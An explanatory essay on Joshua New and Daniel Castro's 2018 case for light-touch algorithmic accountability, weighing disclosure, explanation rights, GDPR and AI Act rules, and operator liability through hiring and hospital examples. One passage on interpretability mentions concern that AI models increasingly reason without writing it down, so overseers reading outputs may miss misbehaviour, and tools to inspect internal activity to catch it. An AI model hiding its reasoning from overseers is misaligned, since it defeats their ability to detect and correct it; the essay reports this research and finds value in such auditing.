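# Joshua New on algorithmic accountability and light-touch AI policy

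## Joshua New's career and the ideas behind the argument

Joshua New is a technology policy specialist who worked at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, in the second half of the 2010s and then at IBM. New is best known for *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018), a report on how governments should treat algorithms. Algorithms are the step-by-step procedures computers use to turn data into a decision, such as whether to lend someone money. New and Castro argued that regulators should hold organisations responsible when the algorithms they use cause significant harm, but opposed any general law requiring organisations to disclose or explain their algorithms.

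Daniel Castro, then the Center's director, co-wrote the report with New, and its arguments belong to both. But the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which the Center is part of, named New as lead author in its press release. "Policymakers should be careful not to jump the gun on regulation," New said in the release, adding that much of what others had proposed would do little for consumers and would be sure to stall innovation. New presented the report at its launch the next day, and by August was calling in *Fortune* for a national AI strategy built on the same principle. The report comes first here because it is the fullest statement of a position that New went on defending.

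### Career

New has two degrees from American University, one in communication, legal institutions, economics and government and the other in public communication. New was working for the Center by January 2016, the date of *5 Q's for Brenden Lake* (New, 2016), an interview with a New York University researcher about a machine learning algorithm that learns somewhat as people do. In May 2018 New was a policy analyst. ITIF's staff biography, *Joshua New*, gives the later title of senior policy analyst and lists publications up to November 2019.

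Regulation takes up only a small part of that list. In 2016 New spoke at or helped present events on open government data, data about sexual assault and data in schools. His 2019 work included a report on drug development and a piece on the opioid epidemic that attributed many deaths to the failure to use data well. Most of this work makes the same complaint, that people suffer because somebody did not use the data they had. An analyst who has spent years on that problem will count a rule that discourages the use of algorithms as a harm in itself. New and Castro do so on their first page, where they object that the popular proposals would all reduce the use of AI.

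New also thought that much of the fear was misinformed. In *Joshua New*, a profile in TheBridge from New's time as a senior policy analyst, New said that science fiction has a huge effect on how people outside technology see AI, and described much of the job as clearing away hype and fearmongering so that policymakers could get to the real issues. New also told innovators to join the conversation and answer the public's concerns.

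New moved to IBM after the Center. A speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes New as a technology policy executive there, covering issues from telecommunications and AI to the environment, and as a senior fellow of the IBM Policy Lab, through which the company makes recommendations to governments. New and two IBM colleagues, Montgomery and Rossi, wrote *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, on the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. They asked lawmakers to concentrate on the organisations that deploy AI, much as New and Castro had.

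The last firm date for New at IBM is February 2024, when IBM's *Foundation models* (2024) thanked him as a member of a working group of the company's AI Ethics Board. He may well have left since. A podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, *Advancing AI Readiness with SeedAI's Austin Carson and Joshua New*, introduces a Joshua New who works at SeedAI, a nonprofit that tries to prepare the United States for AI. He works in the same field, but the episode's description is undated and mentions neither ITIF nor IBM, so he is probably, but not certainly, the same person. If he is, the move is interesting because New and Castro had little patience with speculative fears about technology, while SeedAI's policy work was recommended for $1.5 million under Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures,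 a philanthropic foundation. The grant is not reliable evidence of New's own views, however.

### The Center, ITIF and their interests

The Center publishes reports and commentary, sends comments to government agencies and holds panel discussions on subjects that include AI, privacy, health and open data. New's own work includes opinion pieces for the press, a joint event with the federal standards agency NIST, and comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Center's outlook is openly favourable to technology. An ITIF guide of October 2019, listed among New's publications, treats the "techlash", the growing hostility to large technology companies, as a threat to growth and progress. Castro was still expressing a similar outlook in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, which the Center published in September 2026.

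ITIF is a nonprofit whose donors have included technology companies, so readers have reason to ask who gains from each recommendation. The central one is that regulators should hold the organisation using an algorithm accountable before the company that built it, which suits any company that sells software to others, including IBM. This does not show that donors chose the conclusion, and some of the advice would cost software sellers money. New and Castro thought it might be necessary to require any algorithm involved in judicial decisions to be open-source, which would force a vendor to give up its secrets or lose the contract. They also wanted regulators to have the money to hire technical staff. Each argument needs to be checked separately, because the funding does not show whether it is right.

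### The debate of 2016 to 2018

New and Castro wrote amid alarm about "black box" decisions, made by algorithms whose reasoning outsiders, and sometimes the algorithms' own makers, could not follow. Press reports had described racial bias in the scores that courts used to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, and an advertising system that showed high-paying jobs to men more often than to women. Critics worried that a machine-learning program trained on past decisions would learn past prejudice. If a court had sentenced black defendants more harshly, its software would recommend the same, and judges would take the recommendation as confirmation. Some critics wanted disclosure. Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, said that models with a large effect on people's lives, such as credit scores, should be open to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a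 campaign group, wanted transparency for all AI-based decisions. Others wanted a new regulator. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board in 2017, and the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would keep algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information" about certain automated decisions, was about to take effect.

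### The terms, applied to one bank

Confusion over terms hampered much of this debate, as Lauren Smith of the Future of Privacy Forum complained at the launch panel. One example can clarify most of these terms. Suppose a bank buys a program that scores loan applications, and the software company trained it on records of past loans.

The software company is the *developer* and the bank is the *operator*, because the bank puts the program to use. A bank that wrote its own program would be both. New and Castro want regulators to concentrate on the operator. They compare a biased program to a prejudiced person, whom the law punishes only for acting on the prejudice, for instance in deciding whom to hire. Similarly, a biased loan program doesn't cause anyone to be refused a loan unless a lender uses it.

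ITIF's *Accountability in the Algorithmic Economy* (2018) records that Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed at the launch that operators should answer for their algorithms, but thought that developers should also bear some responsibility for keeping bias out. New and Castro answer this kind of point by arguing that if regulators can punish banks, banks will demand better programs, and software companies will have to supply them or lose customers. That works to the extent that a bank can tell a fair program from an unfair one before paying for it, and a small bank buying a program it can't inspect may not be able to tell.

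*Transparency* means disclosing the program's code, its data or both. The bank might publish the code or show it only to an outside auditor bound to secrecy, which New and Castro recommend for businesses without the expertise to check software themselves. *Explainability* is the degree to which people can be told why the program decided as it did. New and Castro observe that people who ask for transparency usually want explainability. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that existing debts were too high for the income stated without publishing anything, while publishing every line of code could still leave the applicant not knowing the reason.

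New and Castro oppose explanation requirements that apply to algorithms simply because they are algorithms, but they do not oppose explanations in general. American law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and New and Castro say plainly that a lender whose algorithm makes this impossible is breaking the law.

An *impact assessment* is a documented study of a program's possible or actual harms and benefits. A bank, for example, could run a program on old applications before putting it into use and compare the results for different groups of applicants. After a year, it could repeat the comparison on real decisions. New and Castro want lawmakers to require these studies from public agencies that use algorithms to make important decisions, such as who receives welfare benefits, but would let most private companies choose their own methods.

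*Light-touch regulation* means rules limited to specific harms in specific sectors and enforced by existing regulators. A bank that uses a program to make credit decisions would answer to the agencies that already enforce credit law, and would not need a licence from a new algorithm authority. New and Castro cite the internet of the 1990s as a precedent. The United States did not create a single agency for it, and separate regulators handled telecommunications, online commerce and the radio spectrum. Their own principle, *algorithmic accountability*, is meant to work within this arrangement. The bank would be judged by whether it had controls to verify that the program did what the bank intended, and to find and correct harmful results.

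New and Castro's light-touch approach still gives government a role, and they devote a section of their report to rejecting the view that industry can regulate itself. They see three gaps in self-regulation. Sometimes the organisation that makes the mistake does not suffer for it, as when a flawed parole program keeps people in prison with little effect on the court. Sometimes the possible harm is too grave to leave to the market, as with self-driving cars. Sometimes nobody notices the problem, as when a jobs site never considers race but relies on postcodes that act as a proxy for it.

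New and Castro overestimate a bank's incentive to find errors in the program it uses to judge loan applications. They place the bank outside the first gap because it loses money whether it lends to someone who will not repay or refuses someone who would. A bad loan shows up in the accounts, but the bank never learns that an applicant it turned away would have repaid. If the program is too harsh on some group of applicants, the bank loses business it cannot see, so its incentive to find the error is much weaker. Scale makes this worse, as New and Castro acknowledge, because a careless loan officer misjudges a handful of applications a week and a faulty program misjudges hundreds.

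### Precaution and innovation

New and Castro see two general attitudes to new technology behind the particular proposals. They describe the *precautionary principle* as the idea that innovations "must be proven safe before they are deployed". The *innovation principle* is the idea that most innovations overwhelmingly benefit society, so government should remove obstacles to them and add safeguards where public safety requires it. The bank would have to prove its program safe before scoring any applicant under the precautionary principle, while under the innovation principle it could start at once, subject to ordinary credit law, and regulators would step in if harm appeared.

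New and Castro argue mainly from history. They credit American success in the digital economy largely to light-touch policy, and point to a law that stopped governments from taxing internet access, the absence of a comprehensive data-protection law, and Section 230, which shields internet companies from liability for much of what their users do. Amazon, eBay, Google and Facebook grew up under these rules, while Europe chose stricter ones. But it is hard to say how much of the success the rules explain, since the United States also had a huge single market and plentiful venture capital, and New and Castro don't try to separate these effects. They also recall a senator's proposal, from the early decades of the transistor, to license all bugging equipment, which they think would have held back smartphones and baby monitors. The lesson depends on which cases one chooses, however, and asbestos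 and leaded petrol would support a more cautious approach.

Defenders of precaution would also say that the definition does not describe their view. The best-known statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is milder. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lets governments act before harm is fully proven, but does not require innovators to prove that no harm will occur.

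The difference matters because New and Castro say that most of the proposals they reject endorse the precautionary principle. Tutt's agency, which would require trials before release, fits their definition well. O'Neil's call for open credit scores does not, because a bank that had to publish its scoring model could keep lending without proving anything about the model. On the milder reading, a regulator might ask the bank to compare refusal rates across groups before launch, even without proof that the program discriminates. New and Castro accept something very close to this for public agencies, which they would require to produce an impact assessment of any algorithm intended for high-stakes decisions.

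## Deciding whether to require transparency or explanations

New and Castro advise lawmakers to reject any rule that makes organisations disclose or explain their algorithms regardless of how they use them. New made the same case in a July 2018 opinion piece for TechCrunch. According to ITIF's summary, he objected that the two most popular ideas, disclosing source code and explaining decisions, would regulate companies' business models and the inner workings of their algorithms "rather than holding these companies accountable for outcomes".

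Some of the arguments for this advice are that a mandate would hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people for no good reason. Others are that it would catch little harm, or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. A lawmaker can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

### Whether algorithms should face a stricter rule than people

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that nobody can tell whether a company discriminates unless they know the factors behind its decisions. New and Castro reply that the same is true when people make the decisions. Taxi drivers often pass by customers because of their race, and employers discard applications from people with African-American-sounding names. Yet no law requires drivers to report every passenger they pass by, or employers to publish notes on every CV. New and Castro say that a decision serious enough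 to need an explanation needs one whether or not an algorithm was involved. Companies can also avoid a rule that covers only algorithms by having people make the decisions instead.

The principle is reasonable, but the examples weaken the case for it. Racial discrimination in hiring has been illegal in the United States since the 1960s, yet New and Castro cite evidence that it continues. Laws that regulate only outcomes have evidently not been enough, partly because a rejected applicant cannot see how the employer treated the other applicants. It is also practical to require more of software than of people, because a taxi driver would have to stop to write a report, while a program can save the data behind each decision with almost no extra work.

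People are sometimes held to a high standard for explaining their decisions. Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the trade publication Built In that AI models should meet a standard similar to the one in medicine, where a doctor's job includes explaining treatments so that patients can make an informed choice.

New and Castro also think that a mandate would duplicate existing rights. A lender must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a program made the decision, so a second rule for programs would add nothing. That is right about credit, but an American employer can usually reject an applicant without giving a reason. Under New and Castro's principle that people and algorithms should be treated equally, a lawmaker who finds this troubling should require reasons from every employer, whether or not it uses an algorithm. The Center for Data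 Innovation (2019) went further in comments to the FTC, writing that algorithmic decisions should be explainable only where the law already requires it. Taken literally, that would rule out any new right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Equal treatment doesn't justify that limit, because it doesn't settle whether existing rights are sufficient.

### What disclosure would reveal

Reading an algorithm's code may teach the reader very little. New and Castro give the example of Reddit, which disclosed part of the algorithm it uses to rank posts. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and fellow researchers noted that expert programmers then disagreed in public about what that part did. A harder case is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the health data of 700,000 patients. It predicted disease substantially better than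 other methods, but its own developers did not know how it reached its predictions. New and Castro doubt that an outsider could understand it any better. They also cite a warning from the British Government Office for Science that publishing code doesn't prove that an organisation used it in a particular decision.

These examples count against reading code, but there are other ways to investigate an algorithm. Sandvig's group was arguing for audits, in which researchers feed a system different inputs and compare the results, much like sending an employer matching CVs under different names. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, went further and argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, because people can study any system through its design and purpose, or through its inputs and results, even when its internal workings are too complicated to follow. New and Castro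 would probably agree with much of this, since they quote Kroll approvingly on a different kind of check.

Modern AI models strengthen the objection to publishing code. Anthropic has a team that studies how its Claude models work and can inspect every number inside them. The team's main aim used to be to understand the models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it increasingly has to find out why models misbehave. Smith and seven colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers still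 cannot easily decode the numbers inside Claude, after several years of building tools to do so. If specialists with full access find such a model this hard to understand, publishing it will not help a rejected applicant.

But part of Anthropic's reasoning raises a difficulty for New's view that regulation should leave inner workings alone. Lindsey reports a growing concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their answers and written reasoning may miss problems. The team therefore wants better ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, and Anthropic has developed one tool that translates this activity into ordinary text. Lindsey wants such tools for catching misbehaving AI, not for telling someone why a bank refused a loan. This reasoning does not support public disclosure, but it does suggest that an auditor with access to a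 model could find problems that its outputs would not show.

New and Castro add that transparency does not address the root causes of many harms. Black and white Americans use marijuana at roughly equal rates, but police arrest black Americans for it far more often, and publishing a risk-assessment tool's code would not change that. They are right, but the same objection applies to their own proposal, since penalising the tool's operator would not change policing either. With disclosure, a defence lawyer could at least learn that the tool counts such arrests.

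Much of this argument depends on the assumption that advocates wanted companies to publish their source code. Some did, including EPIC and, for credit scores, Cathy O'Neil. But New and Castro also describe people who asked for much less. Barry Chudakov, a market research executive, proposed something like a nutrition label for algorithms, and Ben Wagner of the Centre for Internet and Human Rights wanted companies to say whether a person or an algorithm had made a decision.

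Other proposals from the period were closer to these than to EPIC's. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, wanted core public agencies to stop using black-box systems and to open the systems they did use to public auditing, testing and review, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers call for more accountability in AI systems*. RAND's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018) recommended telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them appeal to a human, but expressed doubt that top-down regulation was the answer to bias. In *Machines don't necessarily fix our biases, they mirror them* (2019), Wood and Altman asked the creators of algorithms to explain their design choices, share data on the consequences and keep monitoring the effects on different groups.

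It is hard to say what most advocates wanted, because nobody seems to have counted them. But public source code was clearly the most extreme demand and the easiest to argue against. A bank can tell applicants that a program scored them, or let an auditor compare its refusal rates, without revealing any secrets. The objections that code is unreadable and that secrets could be stolen therefore barely apply to these milder proposals.

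### Copying, gaming and lost accuracy

New and Castro expect companies to invest less in algorithms if competitors can copy them, and they worry about theft in countries such as China that do little to protect intellectual property. They accuse Frank Pasquale, the law professor who wrote *The Black Box Society* (2015), of dismissing this concern out of hand. Pasquale had written that when companies invoke intellectual property, "their darker motives are also obvious". New and Castro say they can see no motive other than profit, and that a lender profits by judging borrowers accurately.

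However, accuracy does not always serve the customer. A lender can also profit by accurately predicting who will accept a bad deal, and secrecy would help it to do so. Pasquale's larger worry was that companies in finance and internet search use secrecy to avoid scrutiny, so that people cannot challenge judgements that affect them. Pasquale's book recommends "qualified transparency", which would limit who sees an algorithm and how much they see. This is similar to New and Castro's suggestion that businesses could show their code to an outside expert bound to secrecy. Such an inspection would not threaten trade secrets, because competitors would not see the code.

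The gaming argument is that people who know how an algorithm works can manipulate it. New and Castro say that Google once ranked pages with an algorithm called PageRank, using factors such as keywords, and that site owners filled their pages with hidden words to climb the rankings. Google now weighs hundreds of factors, and they think forced disclosure would bring the problem back. They also expect transparency would mostly help people who spread disinformation, in reply to Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, who hoped it would help people see how platforms shape their view of the world.

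They have the history slightly wrong. PageRank scores a page by the links that point to it, and keywords were a separate part of the ranking. Google's founders also described PageRank in an academic paper in 1998, and Google still came to dominate search, with a patent to protect the method. But the general point holds for search, spam and fraud, where a cheat can change what the algorithm measures without changing what it is supposed to detect. Hidden keywords, for example, do not make a page more relevant. The point is much weaker for credit, because an applicant who learns that high debts caused a refusal, and pays them off, has become a safer borrower.

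The argument about accuracy matters most because it applies to requiring explanations as well as to requiring disclosure of code. New and Castro say that complex algorithms are usually more accurate and harder to explain, and quote the data scientists Max Kuhn and Kjell Johnson, who wrote that the most powerful predictive models "are usually the least interpretable". If so, requiring explanations would mean requiring less accurate AI. For self-driving cars, which must not mistake a pedestrian for a picture on a billboard, it would in effect ban the best systems. New and Castro acknowledge that research might eventually remove this conflict.

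Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for many important decisions the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Rudin's paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, deals largely with data that comes in meaningful categories, such as age or criminal record. Rudin reports that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared it properly. One such model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everybody else. On data from Florida it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used and that can draw on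 more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin's team also built a readable model of loan repayment for a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and found it about as accurate as the black-box models.

In comments to the US government signed by Hodan Omaar, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) still maintained that explainability comes at the expense of accuracy. It cited a study of lending by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, who found that restricting lenders to fully transparent models, such as a formula with ten variables, reduces predictive performance. But these economists still favored regulating complex models, through audits that rely on information about what drives particular kinds of wrong prediction, which is a targeted sort of explanation.

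In 2019, the Center for Data Innovation also appealed to public opinion, citing a survey in which only 25 percent of American internet users agreed that it was more important for a diagnostic app to explain its diagnosis than for the diagnosis to be correct. The question presupposes a conflict between accuracy and explanation that Rudin disputes, and someone who puts correctness first may still want an explanation.

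On this evidence, the trade-off is sometimes real but not inevitable. It is most plausible for images and other raw data, which makes the self-driving car a convenient example, and least plausible for the tables of personal facts behind many credit and bail decisions. Rudin also proposed a mandate that avoids the loss of performance New and Castro fear. It would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performed equally well.

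### Means, ends and exceptions

New and Castro's most fundamental objection is that transparency and explainability are valuable only as ways to prevent harm, so a regulator who treats them as the goal may get plenty of disclosure without protecting anybody. This is a good warning, but some people would answer that a person who is denied a loan or detained is owed a reason even if the decision was correct, much as a judge gives reasons for a sound judgment. New and Castro come close to accepting this for the courts, borrowing an argument from Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, that transparency is central to the goals of the justice system.

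New and Castro make their boldest exception for algorithms that influence judicial decisions, which they would require to be open source. They justify this rule, and the impact assessments they want from public agencies, by arguing that market forces are weak in government. Disclosure is also more useful for these algorithms than for most. Tools that estimate a defendant's risk are often fairly simple, with a fixed weight for each factor, so a court can see which factors count and consider whether they should.

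New and Castro's acceptance of the credit laws does not fit this pattern. They believe banks already have strong incentives to make accurate decisions, yet they endorse laws that force banks to give rejected applicants reasons and to investigate disputed information in credit reports. These laws are valuable because even a careful bank can have the wrong facts about someone, and the applicant is often best placed to notice. The same is true of employers and landlords, and New and Castro do not explain why only credit applicants should have a right to reasons.

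### A single regulator for all algorithms

New and Castro also reject proposals for one agency to oversee every algorithm. Their main reason is that harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in health care, and judging either requires knowledge of the field. They concede that existing agencies may lack technical skill, and quote an analyst who said there was "no way" the federal road-safety agency could certify self-driving cars. But a new agency would have the same trouble hiring experts, and it would waste effort on trivial algorithms. Some of its advocates also wanted it to judge whether an algorithm served the public interest, a standard New and Castro consider too vague. Cars give people mobility but also kill more than 30,000 Americans a year, and government regulates their emissions and safety without ruling on whether cars in general are good.

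The argument that regulators need expertise in each field is convincing, but the others are less so. A single agency can treat different algorithms differently. The Food and Drug Administration, on which the lawyer Andrew Tutt modelled his proposed agency, regulates bandages far more lightly than heart valves. If experts are scarce, a shared technical office that lends them to existing regulators might use them better than a dozen agencies competing to hire them.

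### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR took effect four days after the 2018 report came out, and New and Castro use it as their main example of what to avoid. They object that its right to "meaningful information" about certain automated decisions is redundant where people can already demand reasons, and ineffective elsewhere because a company can avoid it by having humans make the decisions. Much of this argument comes from their colleague Nick Wallace, whose article they cite. Wallace and Castro also wrote the Center for Data Innovation's March 2018 study of how the GDPR would affect AI, which New and Castro rely on when they predict that Europe will become second-tier in the technology.

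The objection that companies could escape the right had some merit. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

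The Court explained what the right requires in February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun and Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check had worked, but Dun and Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets. The Court ruled that the credit company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

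This answers several of the 2018 objections. The right does not require anyone to publish source code, so competitors have little to copy, and the Court found a way to protect secrets without letting the company judge its own claim. The right also does not obviously force companies to use simpler models, since they can rerun a complex model with different data to see how the result would have changed. However, Rudin's paper gives a reason for caution. Explanations constructed after the fact for a black box can misrepresent what it did, and the Court asked for the principles actually applied. The case also supports Pasquale, because without the right the customer could not have overcome the claim of secrecy.

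Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act added another right. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. When an organisation relies on such a system for a decision that significantly affects someone, and the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the system does not make the decision alone, so an organisation cannot avoid the duty by adding a human reviewer. It can still avoid the duty by not using AI at all, and to that extent New and Castro's complaint stands.

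The start date of this right is less clear. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed part of it. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the main rules for the listed high-risk systems, in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and another law firm, Steptoe, notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments do not change any date they do not specifically address. On that reading, people have had the right since 2 August 2026. A company might object that no system counts as high-risk yet, because the postponed sections include the article defining which systems are high-risk. Even if that argument succeeded, the GDPR already requires a bank whose program refuses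 loans on its own to explain those decisions.

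## Judging an organisation whose algorithm has caused harm

New and Castro offer a procedure, also shown as a flowchart, for regulators to decide whether to punish an algorithm's operator, the organisation that uses it. The procedure starts when an operator has broken an existing law and caused significant harm. The regulator asks whether the operator could verify that the algorithm acted as intended, then whether it could identify and correct harmful outcomes. Each failure can increase the penalty. An operator that passes both tests may escape punishment, depending on how the harm compares with the benefits.

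### A hiring tool with invented figures

Suppose an employer buys a program to screen job applications, and in three months it forwards 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women to a recruiter. The women's pass rate of 18 percent is only 60 percent of the men's rate of 30 percent. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has long used a rule of thumb that no group's rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe the rule in a *Nature* article reprinted in a course reader, Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. To meet the rule, the program would have to pass at least 240 women. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if men and women had the same odds of passing, a gap this wide would appear less than once in a billion times.

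Failing the 80 percent rule doesn't prove that an American employer broke the law, because the employer can defend a test that disadvantages women by showing that it relates to the job and that the business needs it. But if the program marks down applicants with employment gaps, which more of the women have, and the employer can't show that such gaps predict poor work, the employer has broken the law. The harm is significant because women have lost a chance of a job. New and Castro would not start the procedure for a dating app that arranges bad dates, since its users can simply leave.

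The regulator next asks whether the employer could check that the program was doing what the employer wanted. One control is a *confidence measure*, a score for the program's confidence in each decision. The employer could have told a recruiter to read every application with a score below 80 percent. Another is *procedural regularity*, which means applying the program in the same way every time. With good records, the employer could show that it used the same version and pass mark for all 2,000 applicants. Both controls would help the employer show that it had not rigged the process, but neither would reveal the problem, because a program can apply a bad rule consistently and with high confidence.

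The controls for finding and correcting harm are more useful here. An impact assessment would compare the pass rates of men and women. *Error analysis*, the study of where and why a program goes wrong, could then trace the difference to the employment gaps. If ignoring the gaps raises the number of women who pass to 270 and leaves the men at 300, the ratio rises to 0.9.

Suppose two employers buy this program and get the same results. The careful one first tests it on old applications, finds a ratio of 0.85, keeps records and plans another check after three months. When that check shows 0.6, it suspends the program, finds the cause and has recruiters reread the rejected applications. The careless one switches the program on without testing it, keeps no records and learns of the gap from the regulator. New and Castro would give the careless employer the heaviest sanctions appropriate to the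 harm. They would probably clear the careful one of negligence and then weigh the harms against the benefits.

That distinction is sensible, and it also improves employers' incentives. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to test its software, because a bad result becomes evidence against it. New and Castro expect the operator to show that it had controls, so an employer that never tested its software would be worse off than one that tested it and acted on the results.

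However, New and Castro do not distinguish sanctions from compensation. A careful employer may not deserve a fine, but any woman who lost a job before the check has still been harmed. American employment law already makes this distinction by letting courts award lost pay for unintentional discrimination but requiring proof of intent for punitive damages.

The last step, weighing harms against benefits, is harder to defend. New and Castro take it from a 1980 policy statement in which the FTC said it would not act against a practice whose benefits to consumers or competition outweighed its harms. But the FTC makes this comparison to decide whether a practice is unfair, while New and Castro's regulator makes it after finding that the operator broke the law. In the hiring example, the women bear the harm, and most of the benefit is cheaper recruitment for the employer, which, unlike good faith,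 is not a reason for leniency.

New and Castro worry that operators would stop using algorithms if regulators assumed that any harm outweighed every benefit and called for severe sanctions. They are probably right, but a regulator could also order the employer to fix the program and compensate the women, without fining it.

### Market pressure

New and Castro expect regulators to need this procedure only occasionally, because a flawed algorithm usually hurts the organisation that uses it. If a company learned that its hiring software was racially biased and told others, they write, nobody else would buy it. But the company would first have to discover the bias and then announce it, which would invite lawsuits from applicants the software had rejected. New and Castro do make exceptions for government and for bias that nobody notices, so their optimism about markets depends on how often bias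 goes unnoticed.

Harm from an algorithm can go unnoticed on a very large scale. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Such programs assess about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The researchers compared the program's risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be considerably sicker to qualify.

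This happened because the program predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a program without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it. The proportion of black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

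New and Castro call biased hiring software "provably inaccurate", and assume that a buyer would notice. The health program predicted costs well, so a hospital that checked its predictions against its bills would have found little wrong. The patients it passed over would not have known either. One study can't establish how many algorithms have faults like this, but it shows that private buyers can miss a large one.

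New and Castro's controls would have caught the problem only if the hospital had chosen the right comparison. Confidence measures and procedural regularity would not have revealed it. An impact assessment that compared scores with illness separately for each race would have, but a hospital has little reason to do one in a market that rewards accurate cost predictions.

### Existing law and its enforcement

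New and Castro also assume that existing law already covers most serious harm. For discrimination, this assumption has some support, since American law does not always require proof of intent. Under *disparate impact* doctrine, an employer can be liable if a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group without a good business reason. In *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, a review of the report for the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, Stapp (2018) similarly observed that housing and finance laws prohibit disparate impact and can apply to algorithms without amendment.

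But someone has to enforce the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC, which enforces discrimination law in hiring, moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The EEOC might therefore never apply New and Castro's test to the careless employer in the example. An executive order cannot repeal the statute, so the rejected women could still sue, and states can act too. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This rule fits New and Castro's principle of equal treatment.

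Private lawsuits matter more when regulators withdraw, but IBM has opposed relying on them. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) told senators on the company's behalf that AI rules should be enforced by regulatory agencies "rather than through a private right of action". Montgomery also thought existing common law could settle most questions of liability. New did not sign these answers, but New and Castro's procedure has the same weakness, because it leaves the decision to a regulator who may not want to act.

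### Checks before the harm

Stapp admired New and Castro's 2018 report and shared their dislike of precautionary rules. He pointed out that human drivers caused more than 37,000 deaths in the United States in 2016, so waiting for driverless cars that never kill anyone could lead to thousands of deaths. But he noticed that their flowchart begins after a consumer has suffered an injury, and he wanted regulators and industry to consider good practice in advance.

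Stapp suggested basing expectations on how important the decision is and how complex the algorithm is. Unimportant decisions would probably need no new rules. Important decisions might need some explanation if the algorithm is simple, and might justify mandatory confidence measures, error analysis or proof of procedural regularity if it is complex. New and Castro propose the same controls, but they would mostly count their absence against an operator later, while Stapp would require some of them in advance.

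New and Castro can reasonably reply that operators who expect this procedure will test their algorithms early, and they recommend using the controls throughout an algorithm's development and use. That works if operators expect regulators to catch them and the penalty is large enough to matter. It works poorly for a small company that would go bankrupt before paying for the damage it caused, or for harm as hard to see as the hospital's.

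The case for checks in advance is strongest when the harm can't be undone. New and Castro discuss the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. They accept that a death is a bad outcome even if the operator broke no law. For such cases they recommend copying air-crash investigations, which produce safety advice even when nobody has broken a rule. An operator that ignored the advice would find it harder to show later that it had acted responsibly.

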